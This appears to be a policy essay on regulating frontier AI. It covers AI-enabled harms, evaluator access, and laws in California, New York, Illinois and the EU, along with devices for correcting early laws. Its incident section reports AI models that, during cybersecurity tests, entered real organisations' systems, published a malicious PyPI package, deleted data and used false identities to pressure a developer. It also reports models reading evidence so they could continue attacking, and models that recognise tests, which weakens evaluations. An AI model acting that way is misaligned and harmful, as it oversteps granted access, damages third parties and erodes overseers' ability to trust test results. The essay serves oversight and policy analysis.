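Lawmakers need little foresight to deal with these harms, because fraud and blackmail are old crimes. AI's ability to find software flaws is less straightforward, because it helps both attackers and defenders. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase.

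A recorded flaw has not necessarily caused harm, and recording it lets somebody fix it. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, a share that has barely changed. But if the number of flaws doubles and that share holds, the number exploited also doubles, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026 against fewer than 700 in 2025.

Some documented harms came from safety tests. Developers measure a model's hacking skill by asking it to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three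 organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to PBS, and the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. By September there was more evidence of a pattern. CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

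Anthropic published a fuller assessment that month. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and staff found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering records for an outside investigator. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

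In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 used a throwaway email address to register an account at PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

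### Warning signs

How much these break-ins matter for the future depends on why the models carried them out. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September its researchers had changed their minds. They re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the episode, adding clearer signs that the network was real, and it mostly went on attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same screens without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

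In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic questions how far the result applies to real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real software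 developer to approve malicious code. The Institute said no harm resulted.

For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the Institute's researchers replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person outside the exercise, although it often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models recognised the test. If they recognised it, their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

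That problem affects most test evidence. The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

The evidence of harm is weaker in biology. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The tests did not show that the models would help, and nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would hold back a novice who had that help.

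Another warning sign is the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. When they included other developers' models in one of the main measurements, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

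If models improve faster, people have less time to develop tests, safeguards and laws. Faster progress is not itself a harm, and much of it may be useful.

### Arguments and forecasts

Nobody has documented a catastrophe caused by AI. The usual argument for expecting one is that AI systems are becoming better at working alone, that developers cannot reliably predict their behaviour from tests, and that a capable enough system pursuing the wrong goal might resist correction. The incidents of 2026 support the first two claims. The third is still a forecast, since every Claude model in Anthropic's four cases was pursuing the exercise it had been given, and none hid its actions.

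The International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Newer models are considerably more capable, so that judgement may not apply to them.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models pose low risk. It says the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive fault that nobody has found. It also says that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

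In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and much less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that a model has aims its developers did not intend.

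If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. METR's other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its reviewers thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

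### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders seemed to be getting better access in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, nobody had redacted information important to its conclusions.

In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). That reason is plausible, and possibly a good one on both safety and commercial grounds, but the public cannot check METR's conclusion. METR did publish a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

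*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic. In the public version, released in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. Both versions are defensible, but a legislator who read only the public one would have been less worried.

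The interpretation of incidents also matters. Anthropic's September account of the break-ins corrected its more reassuring July account. An outsider could hardly have made that correction while the transcripts were private. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR access to the records and staff for at least eight weeks.

METR's independence also has limits. It took no payment for the November work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president urged senators to rely on factual information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026). Congress mostly gets that information from companies or with their permission.

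Earlier regulators had a milder form of this problem. Kenya's central bank depended on Safaricom for its monthly returns, but unlike METR, it could require them in any format and withhold approval for new features.

### California: from veto to statute

California was the first American state to try to legislate on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to have safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee large models. The bill would also have required developers to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

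Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, so it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security (Newsom, 2024). He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

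Opponents included OpenAI, which argued that the bill would stifle innovation and drive talent out of the state, according to the law firm Linklaters. In a California State Senate press release, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called the suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Newsom had contradicted himself, because the governor called for safety protocols and the bill's main effect would have been to make anyone spending $100 million on a model write, publish and follow one.

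By the signing deadline, Newsom had approved 17 other AI bills, including measures on deepfakes and child protection. California therefore legislated on documented harms but not predicted ones, much as the evidence-first approach recommends.

Newsom also asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers should use evidence from simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, as well as from harms that had already occurred, because the science of testing AI is immature. They favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful events, but did not endorse any particular bill. They also warned, as Collingridge had, that early design decisions are hard to undo later.

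That was roughly a plan for information duties, and the legislature followed it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* compares the two bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the new law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

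The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it and protect their models from theft. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

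Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who report dangers.

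A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Act therefore requires a version of what METR's table of redactions did by agreement.

Large developers that break these rules face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

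### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the payments news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

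Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could be more useful than another published document because auditors must examine the company's records, not only what it chose to write. Their value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and how much of it they may publish, as METR found in November.

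The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document each model and publish a summary of its training content. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

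The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI, a British research institute. The Commission can now fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU has postponed some of the Act's duties, but not those on general-purpose models.

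To compare these provisions, it helps to distinguish a safety duty, which requires steps that reduce a risk, from a power to stop, which lets officials halt the release or use of a model.

| Provision | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and reports on models | California; New York from 2027 (framework) | Information duty |
| Report serious incidents | California, EU; New York from 2027 | Information duty |
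| Independent annual audit | Illinois from 2028 | Information duty |
| Follow the company's own published framework | California | Safety duty, with content chosen by the company |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | EU | Safety duty |
| Be able to shut a model down | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety duty |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU | Power to stop |

American states have mostly chosen to require companies to disclose information. California also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but this is a modest safety duty because a company can write a framework that commits it to little. A company may also revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

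### What differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI has few developers. One official could know every company that earns more than $500 million a year and trains models at California's threshold. By contrast, Indonesia's task force has stopped more than 11,000 illegal lenders, and Kenya's central bank has received over 800 licence applications. A modest staff should therefore be able to supervise frontier AI developers, if the staff understand the models. Kenya's central bank supervised Safaricom closely under similar conditions.

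Most of the leading AI companies are also based outside most of the countries that use their models. Vietnam's officials, for example, can only regulate local use. California is the exception because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's veto message, so SB 53 applies where many of the developers work.

Other countries benefit from California's law when companies publish their frameworks and model reports. They benefit much less from the incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests. The Act allows officials to pass these reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Foreign regulators would see only anonymised annual totals.

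*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, revised in July 2026. A published framework is useful, but this one gives American and European officials no way to enforce it.

Progress is also unusually fast. About 15 months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. If METR's central estimate held for another 15 months, Anthropic's models would make about as much progress on well-specified tasks in that time as they used to make in 30 months, or closer to 20 months at the low end of METR's range. The line quotas in the Philippines became obsolete in a few years, and a rule naming particular AI tests might become obsolete much sooner.

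Some mistakes with AI may be impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, have been published or stolen. By contrast, Burkina Faso's cotton companies returned to conventional seed within a few seasons, and China abolished its lending platforms, though without returning most of the money. If the forecasts of catastrophe are right, a later law would not help the victims, so waiting would do more harm than it did in any of those cases. But those forecasts have the weakest evidence behind them.

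### Too weak, or too soon?

Those who think the laws are too weak can point to the break-ins of 2026. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

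Anthropic's four break-ins appear to fit none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. In the British case, the model deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. The companies disclosed these events voluntarily, and another developer might have kept quiet without breaking the law.

The 15-day deadline also runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records may never have anything to report. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, when it had reason to search again.

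The fines are another weakness. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to SB 53's heavier duties. The EU's maximum is 15 million euros for a company with revenue of 500 million, and it rises with revenue. Neither fine would matter much to a developer that believed it was about to build the most valuable product in history, and only a power to stop that developer would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's estimate that little time remains before AI systems can improve themselves without human help. On that view, officials who rely on laws that mostly collect reports will learn of the danger too late to prevent it.

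People who think these laws are premature also have a good case. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low. The models that broke into real systems had their usual safeguards off and were in exercises that asked them to attack something. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test computers would have prevented all four incidents. Such isolation is ordinary engineering, and hacking is already illegal almost everywhere. Dickinson would probably say that courts can deal with a company whose software breaks into someone's database, as they have with other careless companies.

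A more interesting argument for waiting is that early laws may require inadequate tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal that the model would behave like this. If lawmakers had written the best available tests into a statute in 2025, the model would probably have passed and been certified. The International AI Safety Report likewise warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

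Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. The report found that recent gains came increasingly from fine-tuning and from using more computing power when a model answers a question. SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning but not for answering questions. Newsom's concern about specialised models also has some support, since BISI reports that 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools carry a high potential for misuse. Many such tools probably need far less computing power than a frontier model, so the thresholds would miss them.

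These are strong objections to detailed safety standards, and they may justify the restraint American legislators have shown. They are much weaker objections to requirements that developers disclose information. If nobody yet knows which tests work, records of what went wrong are the most likely way to find out. A developer may reasonably object to publishing material that helps its rivals, but it has less reason to withhold that material from a regulator that will keep it confidential.

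The critics who want stronger laws have their strongest case here too. Lawmakers can fix the definition of an incident without forecasting a catastrophe, because the events it should have covered have already happened. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and it will cover only the reports that officials have reviewed. If companies report only what the Act requires, the summary could show no incidents for a year in which models from four developers entered other organisations' systems.

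## Can an early law be written so that it can be corrected?

California's legislature would have to pass another bill to widen SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Any parliament can correct a law that way, but it often takes years. Ghana took seven years to replace its mobile money guidelines, and Kenya's Cabinet took ten years to lift a crop ban it had meant to be temporary. Vietnam replaced its AI provisions within months, but before anyone had lived under them, so the change wasn't based on experience with them.

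Lawmakers can also build the correction into the law itself. The available devices differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The law ends |
| Mandatory review | Officials must examine the law and report by a set date | The law stays as it is |
| Framework law | A ministry or agency writes the details and can change them | Old details stay, or companies never get any |
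| Trigger | A duty starts when something measurable crosses a line | The line stays put while the technology moves |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms test a product on a few customers under supervision | The permission runs out |
| Non-binding guidance | Officials publish what they expect, without penalties | Companies may ignore it |

### Laws that expire

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976. It put expiry dates on state agencies, on the theory that a useless agency would fail to justify itself and disappear. Other states copied it, but the results disappointed many supporters. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislators extended most of these early laws with little scrutiny. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits.

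Texas kept its system, in which a commission reviews agencies before they expire. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that a recent round of reviews produced 100 proposed changes to statutes and an estimated $135 million in savings over five years. It also puts the savings since 1985 at $17 for every dollar spent on reviews. These figures suggest that a well-staffed review can find waste, but they don't measure whether the rules protect people better.

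The boldest claim for sunset laws comes from the economists Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who used about 60 years of data to compare American states that adopted the laws at different times with states that had not. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that income per person was about 27 percent higher within ten years of adoption. That is far too large to be a believable effect of a review procedure. The estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers leave out states without a good match. Quandt also works for a think tank and recommends more such laws. It is easier to believe their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years, perhaps because reviewers had cleared a backlog and agencies had then learned how to survive.

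In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* did expire. He also found that temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all laws in Israel's first parliament to 15.41 percent in its nineteenth. One possible explanation for the difference is that an American agency has staff and clients who will fight for it, whereas a temporary statute may have nobody left who needs it. The Israeli figures therefore don't refute the objection that a law with defenders is seldom repealed. He did not find that Israeli legislators were using temporary laws to run experiments, as the theory of sunset clauses supposes they do.

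Legislators may also make a law temporary to win votes for a bill that would otherwise fail. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that this use is improper. It is also risky, since a legislator who expects a bad law to expire may not read it closely. But the legal scholar Gersen, who studied laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thinks temporary legislation should be the normal choice in certain well-defined fields. Newly recognised risks are a natural candidate, because lawmakers expect to know more later.

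An expiry date helps whoever gains when the law lapses. In 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to put expiry dates on energy rules, according to the law firm Jones Day (*Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act*, 2025). Existing rules would get one year and new ones at most five, and agencies could extend them after asking the public about costs and benefits. If an agency lacks the staff to do this on time, a useful rule can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. Manns (*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, 2025) would instead tie expiry to a review of a rule's actual costs and benefits by an agency's own inspectors. He proposes a pilot study to test whether such reviews work.

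In an early law, an expiry date suits a ban better than a duty to provide information. Officials can still assess each variety after a ban on a crop lapses, but if a duty to report AI incidents lapses, legislators lose the records they would need to decide whether to renew it.

### Reviews and delegated rules

A mandatory review leaves a law in force and only requires officials to re-examine it. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep its list of banned practices under review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites that duty and amends the Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The review clause probably contributed little to this change, because "nudification" apps were already causing alarm and an amending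 bill was already going through parliament.

One requirement in the new bans also adjusts without another vote. A company whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such pictures must have adequate safeguards, and the legislators tied "adequate" to the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve. This works only if officials and judges can tell what the state of the art is.

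Framework laws go further by letting someone other than the legislature change the details. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months or revoke the power. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects by about May 2029. The Commission must report before then on how it has used the power, but nobody has to act on the report.

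Delegated powers can go unused, as Indonesia's missing data protection agency shows. They can also benefit the industry they are meant to control. The Omnibus lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements for products where other EU laws provide equal protection. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to argue that their products qualify, and the people a faulty product would injure are unlikely to take part in the discussions. The legislators forbade any reduction in protection, but the Commission decides whether one has occurred, subject to the three-month veto.

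### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A trigger removes some of this discretion by fixing in advance when a duty begins, as California does with its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model needs 10²⁶ operations to acquire a dangerous ability, and lawmakers set the legal threshold at exactly that number. Each year after that, better training methods halve the number of operations needed. The price of an operation also halves every two years.

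| Years after the law | Operations needed for the same ability | Cost of a training run at the legal line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ | $25 million |

After four years, a developer can reach the dangerous ability with a sixteenth of the computing power originally needed, well under the legal threshold. Even the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, would no longer cover such a model after about three years and four months, or after twenty months if methods improved twice as fast.

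The threshold also starts to cover harmless models. When a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $25 million, many more companies can afford one, and some of them will be building ordinary products far behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold would cover the dangerous small models again, but also more harmless ones, so no single threshold avoids both errors.

The EU treats its threshold for systemic risk as a presumption. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can change the threshold itself. California leaves changes to its legislature, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The EU's method is quicker, but it leaves officials more open to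 lobbying and freer to do nothing.

An outdated threshold does little harm if it only triggers a report, but a threshold that halted training would need a better measure than computing power alone.

### Testing a product under supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, announced the first one in 2015. It chose firms that had a genuine innovation and needed help, and gave each a case officer. The firms tested for about six months, reported their results and left the sandbox, often applying for full permission.

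*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. By 2019 the regulator had admitted 118 firms in five groups, 56 of which had usable data. The study compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would join later, which reduces the bias from the regulator picking promising companies. Entry was associated with about 15 percent more capital, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal. A firm's chance of raising money in any quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from a base of 6 percent. Comparing 54 of the firms with 158 similar outsiders gave nearly the same result.

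The effect faded after about two years. The 15 percent figure is also uncertain, because firms raised nothing in most quarters and percentage estimates are unreliable when so many values are zero. The rise in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that participants were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

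*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found less favorable results. Participants did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but no better than they had before entering it, which suggests that the regulator had mostly picked stronger companies. The fundraising comparison included only 38 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also found that after one firm entered, more start-ups appeared and raised money in the same industry.

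Neither study measured whether the regulator went on to write better rules, which is what matters most for an early law. Most of the evidence on that comes from regulators themselves. In early 2019 CGAP and the World Bank Group (2019) surveyed 62 financial regulators and got replies from 28 countries. Half of the respondents had changed their rules because of what they learned, according to the consultancy Mondato's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. Officials who run a sandbox have some reason to say it was useful, though an outsider can at least check whether a rule changed.

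About 70 percent of financial sandboxes were in emerging and developing economies by 2020, according to the World Bank (2020). Few of these had many firms. Mondato found that among developing countries only Bahrain, Indonesia and Thailand had enrolled as many as ten, and none of those is among the world's poorest countries. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* called evidence of impact scarce. A regulator with six staff that assigns a case officer to each firm may have no one left to look for unlicensed lenders. Kenya's central bank got much the same benefit without a sandbox, through its letter to Safaricom.

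The AI Act requires every EU country to have an AI sandbox, but the Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. Sandboxes may help a hospital or a start-up test a diagnostic tool, but they suit frontier models less well. A financial sandbox protects the public by limiting the number of customers, whereas the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests that involved no customers, so a sandbox for such models would have to contain the model itself.

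### Guidance first

Guidance is the easiest rule to correct, since a ministry can usually rewrite it without a vote. It is a form of soft law, a term that also covers codes of conduct and private standards. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the American law professor Gary Marchant argues for starting with soft law because AI changes too fast for statutes. He adds that a well-established guideline can gain legal force when courts hold companies liable for ignoring it.

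However, about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes on AI that Marchant and a colleague collected had no public mechanism for making sure that promises were kept. Marchant thinks the exceptions work because outsiders enforce them. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. AI companies have fewer such outside enforcers, and Marchant admits that guidelines are hardest to apply where following them would reduce profits. Guidance is therefore a reasonable first step with a few well-known firms that fear a stricter law, but it would have done nothing about Indonesia's illegal lenders.

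### Europe moves its own deadline

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties spread over several years. Duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Similar duties on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to apply a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these deadlines.

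| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The official reason was that Europe was not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law means by, say, an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and had published one standard by October 2026.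 Many governments had also not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

Ojanen and colleagues describe the Omnibus as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that Brussels only gained time without fixing the problem (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

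When lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties, they had learned only that their own institutions were late. They could not have learned how well the duties worked, which is the lesson that matters for an early law, because the duties had never applied. The late institutions were still a good reason to wait, since companies would have paid to comply with rules that few authorities could check.

The Omnibus also made changes that late standards don't explain. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This is the only major duty that legislators softened after it had taken effect, and the evidence they cited was about the burden on companies, particularly small ones. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI in regulated products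 out of the high-risk category.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in the extra sixteen months can therefore stay outside the rules, possibly for years. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

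But the Omnibus also added two bans and strengthened the powers of the Commission's AI Office. The Office can now inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and charge them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. A government in full retreat from regulation would probably not have added these measures. The Omnibus seems to combine a justified delay, some concessions to industry, and a response to one documented harm.

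The legislators might have avoided the rush with a trigger. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission declared the standards and guidance ready, but no later than the dates that now apply. Without those final dates, the industry experts who help write the standards could have postponed the law by working slowly. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the dates because companies wanted certainty. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

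Another objection based on certainty is that firms will not invest under rules that may vanish. Cornelli and colleagues note that investors hesitate to back a firm when the rules for its products are unclear. This is a stronger argument against surprise changes than planned ones, since an investor can allow for a review date or a published trigger. It is also an argument against having no rules. The companies with the best reason to complain are those that prepared for August 2026. They paid for compliance staff and documents more than a year before they needed them, while competitors who had bet on a delay paid nothing. Both groups will take that into account when they plan for December 2027.
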